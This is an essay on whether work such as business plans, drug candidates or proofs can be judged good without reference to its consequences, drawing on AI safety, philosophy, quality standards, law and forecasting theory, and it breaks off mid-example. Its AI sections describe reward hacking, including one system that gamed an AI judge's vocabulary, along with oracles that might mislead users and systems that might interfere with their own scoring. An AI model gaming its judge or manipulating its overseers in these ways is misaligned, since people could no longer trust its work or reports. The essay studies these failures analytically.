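# Whether a deliverable's quality can be defined without reference to its downstream consequences

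## The question and the terms it needs

A business plan seems good if the business would succeed. A drug candidate, meaning a molecule that a company proposes to develop into a medicine, seems good if it would work in patients. In both cases, the ordinary sense of "good" refers to events after the work is delivered. A mathematical proof seems different, because a reader can check it line by line and it stays valid even if nobody ever uses it. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers face the question of whether the quality of a plan or a drug candidate can also be defined without reference to later events. The same question now arises in AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm.

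A *deliverable* is a finished piece of work that its maker hands to someone who will use it, such as a plan, a report, a design, a proof or a proposed drug. The *judge* is the person, trained model or fixed procedure (such as a set of software tests) that scores it. An *output-directed objective* concerns only properties of the work, as in "write a business plan whose cash-flow forecast adds up". A *world-directed objective* concerns how the world turns out, as in "make this business profitable".

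AI safety researchers care about the difference because a body of theoretical work suggests that a sufficiently capable system optimizing for almost any outcome in the world will tend to seek power and preserve itself, since both help with nearly every goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites this work. An output-directed objective seems to avoid the problem, because a system trained only to write sound plans appears to gain nothing from controlling the market in which somebody might carry them out.

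The hard case is an objective such as "write a business plan that would succeed". Grammatically, it describes the plan, but success happens in the world, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the objective concerns the deliverable or its consequences.

### Three ways to score a deliverable

*Scoring on sight* means judging the work by properties that the judge can check in the work itself. *Scoring by predicted effects* means judging it by what the judge expects to happen if someone uses it. *Scoring by actual results* means judging it by what happened after someone used it.

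| | Business plan | Drug candidate |
|---|---|---|
| On sight | Do the sums agree? Does the plan name a customer, a price and a source of funds? | Is the molecule pure and stable? Does it bind to its target protein in a test tube? |
| By predicted effects | An investor estimates the chance that the firm will be profitable in five years. | A pharmacologist or a computer simulation estimates how many patients would improve. |
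| By actual results | The investor reads the firm's accounts five years later. | Doctors compare treated and untreated patients in a clinical trial. |

Let $y$ be the deliverable, and let $U(w)$ be the value that the judge places on outcome $w$. Scoring on sight computes some function $f(y)$ of the work alone. Scoring by predicted effects computes $E_M[U(w) \mid \text{someone uses } y]$, the average of $U$ over the possible outcomes of using $y$, weighted by their probability under $M$. $M$ is the *judge's model*, the beliefs or simulation from which the judge predicts effects. To score by actual results, the judge waits to see which outcome $w$ occurs and then computes $U(w)$.

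The case of predicted effects is hard because we can fairly describe the procedure as judging either the work or the world. A computer can evaluate the formula before anyone has used the plan, because it needs only $y$ and $M$ as inputs. In that respect it resembles scoring on sight. But $U$ is still a function of the world, and a plan gets a high score only because of what the judge expects to follow from it.

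Actual results also differ from quality, because a recession can make a sound plan fail and a competitor's bankruptcy can make a poor one succeed. Results also come late, and they exist only for work that somebody chose to use. Investors and drug companies therefore rely on checks and forecasts for most of their decisions, though only field data can show how well these match later results.

### Training and searching against a score

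A score starts to shape an AI system once engineers use it to choose between outputs or between versions of the system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of making these choices with a score.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this process as strengthening whichever internal computations led to well-rewarded behaviour. If a judge gives higher marks to business plans with long financial tables, training strengthens whatever in the model produces long tables. How well the businesses would do affects the adjustment only if the judge's score reflects it.

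Engineers can also search for high-scoring responses without changing the model's weights. The simplest method is best-of-N, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as generating N candidate responses and returning the one with the highest score. The remaining method in Wahi's comparison is to revise the instructions given to the model, keep the revisions that raise the score, and reuse them on later tasks.

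*Selection pressure* is the tendency of all these procedures to favour whatever raises the score. It occurs even if the model doesn't understand the judge or have any aim. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's business plans happens to contain a passage that fools the judge into giving top marks. A sample of 10 plans has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such plan, while a sample of 1,000 from the same model has about a 63 percent chance. If a sample includes one, best-of-N will pick it.

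*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measurement, without improving the intended outcome. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong pressure to optimize it. In a production system described by Wahi, a change to the instructions raised the share of the system's explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

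The problem is old and persists. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent whose badly specified reward led it to collect reward at the expense of other measures of success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. More recently, however, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports tests in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

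An inaccurate score does not always lead to hacking. As Wahi points out, a judge that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, and searching against its scores does no harm. Hacking depends on whether the errors favour some outputs over others, and whether the training or search can reach those outputs. This is true of every scoring method. A checklist can reward plans that satisfy its items but are otherwise worthless. A simulation of patients can reward molecules that do well only because the simulation is wrong about them. Scoring by actual results avoids both problems but can still be hacked, as when a firm reaches its profit target by fraud.

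### Tool AI and the 2012 exchange

The idea of an AI that produces plans and does nothing else became a subject of debate in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea to Karnofsky's 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

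Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky then wrote out tool and agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the alternatives that also scored well. Karnofsky argued that neither step of the tool's program is an instruction to maximize anything, and that there is therefore no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive.

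Karnofsky's tool scores routes by their predicted effects. A route is good because the driver would arrive soon, and the estimate of likely traffic is a forecast. The safety claim rests entirely on the program stopping after it displays the highest-scoring route.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just show the plan" is short in English but far from a specification. A planning oracle (Yudkowsky's name for such a system) still needs a representation of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search among far more plans than it could ever examine, and a way to explain the result. Each of these needs a criterion. Explaining the result is particularly difficult. If the oracle outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, human experts may be unable to check the prediction, in which case the user has to take the plan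 on trust.

Yudkowsky then considered what the criterion for a good explanation might be, using an example from a reader. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that death is near and certain, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer turned out to be accurate, so it would meet a criterion of accurate belief. If the criterion is a good outcome instead, the oracle may do best by telling the patient something false that leads to better behaviour. Yudkowsky claimed only that the criterion still has to be written and that writing it is as delicate for a tool as for an agent, not that any particular failure was certain.

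Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, made the same point about the summary. The best plan for a large goal will probably be a long list of obscure steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email, and users will judge it by the tool's description. If a summary counts as good when people in the future would agree that it was good, then a plan to alter people's minds until they agree would score very well. One commenter objected that this assumes a tool whose reasoning nobody can read, whereas Karnofsky probably had a more transparent and less powerful system in mind. That objection fairly limits Armstrong's argument, but it concerns how well people could catch a bad plan and doesn't settle what makes a plan good. Another commenter argued that expected consequences are the natural basis for measuring a plan's quality, and that without them it may be hard to specify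 a good plan at all.

### Two separate questions

The 2012 exchange mixes a question of definition with a question of optimization, and answering the first does not settle the second. The question of definition is whether anyone can say what makes a deliverable good without mentioning its consequences. The question of optimization is whether scoring work by its predicted effects makes a system optimize the world after all.

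Even if a good business plan can't be adequately defined without reference to what would happen to the business, a system that writes such plans might still not be steering events. The discussion under Armstrong's post centered on the difference between two things a planning system could do, with a bridge as the example. It could report the design that would make the sturdiest bridge if someone built it. Or it could predict how the engineers will react to its report and choose the report most likely to result in a sturdy bridge, even if that means misleading them. Both procedures rely on predictions about bridges, but only the second chooses the report for its effect on the engineers.

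Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction in their proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. The system may predict the effects of actions, including the effects of releasing its own answers, but its training signal may not depend on those effects. In this "consequence-invariant" training, the system is fitted to a fixed set of data, and no version of it is rewarded or penalized for what its answers brought about. Their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the training process, and they have not yet specified a complete algorithm for preparing the data, so the proposal shows that the separation is coherent but not whether it is practical. Some people doubt that the separation matters much when a system searches for plans. In the discussion thread *why not tool ai*, for instance, one respondent argues that the important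 sense of "agent" is simply a process that searches for an output according to its modelled consequences.

Now suppose the opposite, that a judge can score some kind of work perfectly from the work alone, as a proof checker does with a formal proof. The system that produces the proofs could still end up with aims about the world, because a high score is an event in the world that a physical computer records and engineers act on. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two kinds of system that could do well in such training. One pursues the reward itself, and might interfere with the scoring if it had the chance. The other has some long-term aim and earns high scores because they lead engineers to use it. Confining a system to written answers doesn't remove its influence on the world either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that a question-answering machine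 in a persistent world is still an agent, with text as its only kind of action.

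## What "good work" means in philosophy, quality management and law

Manufacturers, courts and professions had to judge the quality of work long before anyone proposed an AI that only writes plans. Under most of their standards, a single item can be good regardless of what happens to it later. But most of these standards also depend on what items of that kind are for, which is hard to state without mentioning effects.

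### Goodness of a kind

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" has no complete meaning until someone supplies a noun. He called such adjectives attributive. "Big" is another, since a big flea is still a small animal. "Red" is not attributive. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car.

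On this view good knives, good plans and good proofs need not share any property. Geach compared "good" to "the square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has exactly one square. In the same way, "good" has a definite content for each kind of thing, and to find it we usually have to find out what the thing is for. Somebody who doesn't know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means.

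Geach also rejected the theory, then popular at Oxford, that to call something good is mainly to recommend it. We can call a man a good burglar without commending him, and a person who cares nothing for cricket can still say what makes a good batting wicket. If that is right, someone can judge a piece of work by the standard for its kind without wanting anything from it.

In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson called a kind "goodness-fixing" if a thing can be good as a member of that kind. Umbrellas, carving knives and lawnmowers qualify. Pebbles do not, because a pebble can be good for skimming but not good as a pebble. James Lenman discusses the book in "Thomson on Goodness", an essay in *Metafísica y Persona* (2018).

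Thomson argued that "a good lawnmower" has a clear meaning but "a good state of the world", like "a good pebble", does not. Her target was consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one that makes the world contain the most good. If she was correct, the quality of work could hardly depend on whether it leads to a good state of the world. Lenman thinks she went too far. When two good people are happily married, nearly everyone would say that this is a good thing, and they would mean more than that it is good for the couple. The dispute matters less for deliverables than it seems to, because even if no general measure of good outcomes exists, the standard for lawnmowers still refers to a particular outcome, short grass.

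Thomson's account fits some deliverables better than others. "Document" seems to be a kind like "pebble", since documents have no shared purpose. "Business plan" and "drug candidate" seem closer to "lawnmower", because anyone who understands the words knows roughly what the thing is supposed to do.

### Whether a function already refers to effects

Georg Henrik von Wright examined the link between a tool's properties and its goodness in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). In his example, a man who is carving meat and wants smooth slices says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. It is a causal fact that the sharper knife cuts more smoothly, and this may not be true for some materials. But the smoother-cutting knife is better as a matter of logic, because for someone who wants smooth slices "better knife" means "smoother-cutting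 knife". If the man were cutting open the pages of a book, sharpness would be no particular virtue.

A judge who scores knives by inspection would test how sharp the edge is. This test works only if sharp edges produce smooth cuts, and if they don't, the judgment was false. Von Wright adds that such judgments usually contain a "conjectural element". Calling a knife better is partly a prediction about how it will perform, and if it performs worse than we expected, we may say we were wrong to think it better.

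The function of a knife refers to effects, but it doesn't follow that the quality of one knife depends on what that knife goes on to do. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, describe the difficulty in terms of time. The function of a nutcracker today is to break open nuts later, but it may never be used on one, so the description of its function mentions a future event that may never happen.

One solution is to define an item's function by its history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that an item has a function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and exists because they did. An item can also inherit a function from its maker, if the maker has one. A can opener too defective to open a can is still for opening cans, because of its history. Millikan accepts the strange consequence that if scattered molecules happened to form an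 exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate's heart would pump blood but would not have pumping blood as its function.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, applies the historical theory to manufactured things and argues that neither the maker's intentions nor current uses can determine what an artifact is for. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, by contrast, holds that an object must have an intended function to be a telephone, which is why telephones can always malfunction. Under both theories, a broken or unused item can keep its function.

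It helps to keep three kinds of effect apart:

- the typical effects of a kind, such as the cutting that knives are for;
- the effects that one item would have in normal use;
- the effects that it actually has.

A well-made parachute that is never used is still a good parachute. We call it good because it would open if somebody jumped with it, and we care about that because of what parachutes are for. Its quality therefore doesn't depend on its actual effects, but we can't explain that quality without mentioning the effects it would have if used and the effects parachutes are meant to have.

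The typical effects of knives and parachutes are easy to find out because there are millions of examples, but a business plan for a particular firm in a particular town has no comparable set of examples. Von Wright noted that we divide kinds more finely when their members serve some purposes better than others, so a knife might be a good mutton-carving knife and a poor pork-carving knife. If we divide plans until each one suits its circumstances, we may end with a kind that has a single member. That kind has no typical effects, so we can judge the plan only by predicting what would happen if the firm followed it. The more a deliverable is tailored to one situation, the closer judging it as "good of its kind" comes to scoring it by its predicted effects.

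A formal proof is the clearest exception. Its purpose is to establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and a valid proof does this through its form alone. A checker therefore directly examines the property that matters, without relying on a causal link that might fail.

### Conformance and fitness for use

Quality managers face the same choice in practice, because a factory must decide every day which items to ship. David Garvin's *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1984) sorts the competing definitions into five approaches from different disciplines. The short definitions below follow a lecture slide, *Definitions of Quality*, and the last column applies each to the business plan from the earlier examples.

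| Approach | Quality is | A good business plan is one that |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | excellence | an experienced reader recognises as excellent |
| Product-based | the quantity of certain attributes | has more of something desirable, such as more detailed forecasts |
| User-based | fitness for intended use | helps its owner to run or finance the firm |
| Manufacturing-based | conformance to specifications | contains everything that the bank's template requires |
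| Value-based | quality in relation to price | is worth what the consultant charged for it |

An evaluator can apply the product-based and manufacturing-based definitions by inspecting the deliverable. To apply the user-based definition, the evaluator must predict whether the deliverable will satisfy its users or wait to find out. The transcendent definition seems to avoid consequences, but its supporters hold that people can recognise quality and cannot define it precisely. *Emerging Trends and Conclusions* (2016) concludes that the approach therefore has little practical use.

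Most of the argument in industry has been between the manufacturing-based and user-based views. Philip Crosby defined quality as "conformance to requirements", and Joseph Juran defined it as fitness for use. Crosby's definition is attractive because it can give a yes-or-no answer. If the drawing calls for a shaft 20 millimetres wide, give or take 0.01, an inspector with a gauge can check it without knowing what machine the shaft will go into. Juran's definition covers cases where every shaft matches the drawing but the machine still doesn't work.

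McConnell (2002), in *Real Quality For Real Engineers*, prefers Crosby's definition for software, but notes that many projects identify only some of the customer's requirements. A program can then meet every written requirement and still be of little use. A follower of Crosby can fairly reply that the unwritten needs were requirements too, but this makes conformance much harder to check, because the inspector must work out what the customer needs, which means thinking about use. Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, presents the two definitions as different views of the same software, with users looking for fitness for purpose and manufacturers for conformance to specification.

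The international standard ISO 9000:2015 defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. "Inherent" means existing in the object, so a product's price is not part of its quality. This half of the definition is output-directed. But the standard also defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, implied or obligatory, and customers' needs mostly concern what will happen when they use the product. Under ISO 9000, quality therefore depends on characteristics of the object itself, but the requirements used to assess them come from outside it.

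Software engineers distinguish a product's quality from its quality in use. The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 contained one model for product quality, with eight characteristics such as reliability, security and maintainability, and another for quality in use, with five, including effectiveness, satisfaction and freedom from risk. A 2023 revision moved quality in use into a companion standard, ISO/IEC 25019. Engineers can assess much of a program's product quality from its code and its behaviour in tests, but its quality in use depends on who uses it and in what circumstances. The same medical records program might serve a clinic well and slow down an emergency department.

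The same division appears in the distinction between verification and validation. Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right versus building the right product. Suppose a specification requires software to alert nurses whenever a patient's heart rate passes a certain limit. Verification would show that the alarm sounds at that limit, while validation might show that it sounds so often that nurses stop responding. Engineers usually validate a product by having representative users try it under realistic conditions, so they use a small sample of actual results to predict the rest.

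If "good" meant only "meets the specification", validation could reveal no further defects once a product had passed verification. Engineers still do both, which is some evidence that they regard conformance as a guide to quality rather than the whole of it. This is weaker evidence about the meaning of "quality" than about good practice, however, since a firm might validate its products only to keep its customers.

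### What the law makes a supplier answer for

Courts need a standard they can apply after something has gone wrong, without holding every supplier responsible for bad luck. American sales law offers two such standards, both from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose rules on the sale of goods almost every US state has adopted.

Section 2-314 requires, among other things, that goods sold by a merchant who deals in goods of that kind be fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 applies when the seller has reason to know what particular purpose the buyer has and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods. The goods must then be fit for that purpose. The official comment gives the example of shoes. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a certain pair for climbing mountains.

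The ordinary purposes of goods correspond to the typical effects of their kind, and a buyer's particular purpose creates something like von Wright's narrower kinds. The seller does not promise in either case that the climb will succeed. If the boots were fit for climbing and an avalanche carried the climber away, the seller has not broken the warranty. Fitness depends on what the goods could do when the seller delivered them, though a court may well take an accident as evidence that they were unfit.

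Common-law countries usually judge services, especially professional advice, by the standard of care. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors had given without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. The test compares the doctor's conduct with that of other competent doctors, so Bolam's injury did not determine whether his treatment had been good enough.

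*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody in the profession knew of the danger from such cracks at the time of the accident.

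Professional custom is not the only way to set the standard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking a precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it and $L$ is the loss that the accident would cause. Suppose that a precaution costs \$1,000 and would prevent an accident that has a 1 percent chance of causing \$500,000 of damage. The expected loss is \$5,000, so leaving out the precaution is negligent, even if no accident happens and nobody ever sues. Hand's formula is a clear case of scoring by predicted effects. It shares with the *Bolam* test only the refusal to let the actual result decide.

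French lawyers make the contrast explicit with two terms they usually credit to the jurist René Demogue in the 1920s. Someone with an obligation of means (*obligation de moyens*) must make a proper effort, while someone with an obligation of result (*obligation de résultat*) must bring about the promised outcome. In the 1936 *Mercier* case, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that a doctor undertakes to give conscientious care in line with established science, but not to cure. A carrier of goods, by contrast, must deliver them. If a parcel doesn't arrive, its owner need not prove carelessness, and the carrier generally escapes liability only by showing something like an unforeseeable event outside its control.

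French courts tend to impose an obligation of result when the supplier largely controls the outcome, and an obligation of means when chance or other people play a large part. This suggests that results are a fair test of a parcel delivery but a poor test of a business plan, whose success depends heavily on chance and other people.

Health researchers have tried to measure how conduct affects results. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing medical care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including staff and equipment; process is what doctors and nurses do, such as giving a heart attack patient the recommended drug; and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. Donabedian did not think outcomes were automatically the best measure, since patients differ in how ill they are to begin with and some results take years to appear. But he also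 insisted that a process measure is only as valid as the evidence that the process improves health. A hospital can score perfectly on process and still give poor care if the procedure it reliably performs is useless.

### How people mix up decisions and luck

The law does not judge by results alone, but people commonly let results sway their judgment. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can rate a decision's quality without being influenced by its outcome. They told their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker had known, including the chance of each outcome, so the result gave the subjects no further information about how wise the choice had been.

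In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

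| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Difference that a good outcome made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.91 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, from −30 to 30, and competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.90 and 3.41 points higher |
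| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

Subjects may not have had all the facts in the medical cases, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take \$200 or an 80 percent chance of \$300. Students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the \$200 instead, their ratings still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

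In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked students whether the outcome should count. The bias remained even when they excluded the ratings of students who thought it should. They also told the students that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, so a death could not reflect clumsiness in that physician's surgery.

The fifth experiment paired questionable reasoning with good luck and sensible reasoning with bad luck. Another student drew cards for both players, and each won \$20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck. This was questionable because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck contains many reds. In another version, the student switched after losing with the mystery deck, which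 was sensible. Of the 29 people who saw the questionable switch after a win, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the sensible switch after a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The subjects were students, and in many comparisons they gave both versions the same rating. A much larger replication removes some of the doubt. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The good outcome raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is much less precise.

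These experiments show that actual results are a poor measure of a decision when the judge already knows the odds, but not that consequences are irrelevant to its quality. Baron and Hershey assume that the quality of a decision depends on how likely each outcome was and how desirable it would be, and they quote the psychologist Ward Edwards that evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Stakes and odds are predicted effects, so in the notation used earlier, Edwards would grade a decision by $E_M[U(w) \mid \text{someone uses } y]$ and ignore the $w$ that happened to occur.

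Baron and Hershey also describe cases where it is reasonable to look at results. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decision was careless. The judge can also learn the odds from a series of results, such as repeated draws from the mystery deck. People judging real plans and reports often know less than the maker and haven't been told the odds.

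### Deriving a standard and applying it

Someone who wants to define quality without consequences can accept nearly all of this. Even if people arrived at every useful standard by studying effects, it doesn't follow that anyone has to study effects to apply one. A fire code might require that a door withstand a test furnace for 60 minutes. Engineers chose the figure to give people time to escape, but the inspector only checks how long the door lasted. The door maker's task, "build a door that lasts 60 minutes in this furnace", is an output-directed objective.

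In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls similarly distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. We might defend the rules of baseball on the grounds that they make a good game, but a batter who wants a fourth strike because it would improve this particular game has misunderstood what playing by the rules means.

The reply succeeds on the narrow point. A committee can choose a function $f(y)$ because, among the doors and buildings it knows, high-scoring doors tend to save lives. But the function itself contains no $w$ or $U$, and a machine could compute it without a model of fires.

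But passing the test isn't what "good door" means. Suppose that a door lasts 60 minutes in the furnace and then, in a real building, fills a corridor with poisonous smoke. People would say that the standard was wrong. They couldn't say so if a good door were simply one that meets the standard. Validity in a formal proof is different, because there is no further fact about the world that could show a valid proof to be invalid after all. (A theorem about a bridge can of course rest on false assumptions about steel, but then the proof is valid and the assumptions are at fault.)

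The gap between $f$ and what people care about may do no harm for years, until conditions change. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and many tug owners at the time did not supply one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new equipment. Cheap radio had changed what a careful owner could do, but the customary standard had not changed. Hand had to consider what would have happened if the tugs had carried radios in order to find the fault in the custom.

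Reward hacking can make a standard fail even when conditions stay the same. A checklist for business plans may be quite reliable when ordinary founders fill it in, because a founder who has estimated costs and named competitors has usually thought about the business too. But a writer who produces the answers without that thought gets the same score.

In 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as steering position and speed to recognise an official emissions test. The cars met the limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Less deliberate cases are common too. American hospitals once had to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Researchers found that some hospitals, to meet the target, were giving antibiotics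 to patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. The organisations responsible extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

Changed conditions and exploitation both break the correlation between high $f$ and good results. The committee knew that this correlation held for a certain range of items and circumstances. New technology changes the circumstances in which the items are used. An optimizer changes the items themselves, and a powerful one is especially likely to produce items unlike any the committee studied, because it searches far more possibilities than human makers would try.

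Standard-setters can add a rule whenever they find a gap, or they can use an open-ended term, as lawyers do with "reasonable care" and "fit for ordinary purposes". An open-ended term covers cases that nobody listed, so a founder or a car maker can't escape it by satisfying the letter of a checklist. But to apply the term, a judge must consider what the work would do. The judge is then scoring the work by its predicted effects again, and any errors in those predictions affect the score. Designers of AI benchmarks, which are mostly fixed lists of tasks, face the same choice.

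Adding rules can also bring consequences into a system's training, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep them out. Suppose engineers train a system to satisfy a standard, see how its work turns out, revise the standard and train the system again. Each version of the standard concerns only the work, but over many rounds the engineers choose which versions to keep based on the results, so the results influence what the system learns. This influence is slight if a committee revises the rules once a decade, and the committee has time to notice what kind of work its rules encourage. But if an automatic process revises them after every batch of results, the engineers are in effect scoring the work by its actual results.

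## What theorems about forecasts and advice show

It seems we can define a weather forecast's quality without mentioning its use. The forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and a judge later compares that number with whether it rained. The judge has to wait for the weather, but the forecast doesn't cause the rain. Some forecasts do change what they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of scoring since the mid-twentieth century, and several of their theorems bear on whether a forecast's accuracy is independent of its use.

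### Accuracy and usefulness

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own best judgment, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps somebody make a better decision. A forecaster who privately expects a 30 percent chance of rain but announces 60 percent, to avoid complaints from people caught in the rain, has given an inconsistent forecast. Outsiders can rarely check for this, and Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess consistency in the forecasts they studied.

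A forecast's quality often doesn't match its value to users. A guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, on checking forecasts gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. A forecast that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each storm in the wrong spot can score badly and still be useful.

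Murphy also reported that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that a forecast can gain in measured quality while losing value if the measure captures only one aspect of quality. So we can't simply define quality as accuracy and leave value to the users. In 1884, for example, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that about 97 percent of his tornado forecasts had been correct. Critics pointed out that he would have been right about 98 percent of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. Forecasting "no tornado" every day would therefore have had a higher percentage correct, even though it would have warned nobody.

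Percentage correct is a crude measure, and someone who wants to define quality by accuracy can fairly ask for a better one. But there are many better measures, and they can rank the same forecasts differently.

### When one source of information is better for everyone

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) examined when one source of information is better than another for every user. A source is anything that gives results with known probabilities in each state of the world, such as a laboratory test on a drug candidate that may be good or bad. One source is more informative than another if every user, whatever their options and stakes, can do at least as well with it. In the notation of *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), source $P$ is more informative than source $Q$ if $V(P) \geq V(Q)$ for every decision problem, where $V$ is the best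 average payoff a user can get with that source.

This definition mentions nothing but uses. Blackwell's theorem shows that it is equivalent to a condition that mentions no uses at all, namely that the worse source is a degraded copy, or "garbling", of the better one. Somebody who saw only the better source's results could imitate the worse source by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. If each row of the matrix $P$ gives the probabilities of the first source's results in one state of the world, and $Q$ does the same for the second source, the condition is

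$$Q = PM$$

for some matrix $M$ of probabilities that describes the noise and is the same in every state.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove, because anyone with the better source can add the noise themselves and so can't do worse than someone with the copy. The other half is that if no amount of noise turns the first source into the second, some user is better off with the second. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this with a game. One player chooses the losses that follow from each result, trying to make the first source do worse than the second, and the other chooses the noise. If the first source is at least as good in every decision problem, the second player has a single choice of noise that works against all possible losses, which is possible only if $PM$ equals $Q$. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the equivalence only for two possible states. His *Equivalent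 Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a proof that also covers sources with infinitely many possible results.

The theorem helps those who want to define quality without reference to consequences, because where its condition holds, we can rank two sources by their structure alone. But *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) describes this ranking as only a partial order. In many pairs, neither source is a degraded copy of the other, so the theorem can't rank them.

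Suppose a company has 200 drug candidates, 100 good and 100 bad, and can screen them with one of two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates caught | 90 | 60 |
| Good candidates cleared | 60 | 90 |
| Misses (bad candidates cleared) | 10 | 40 |
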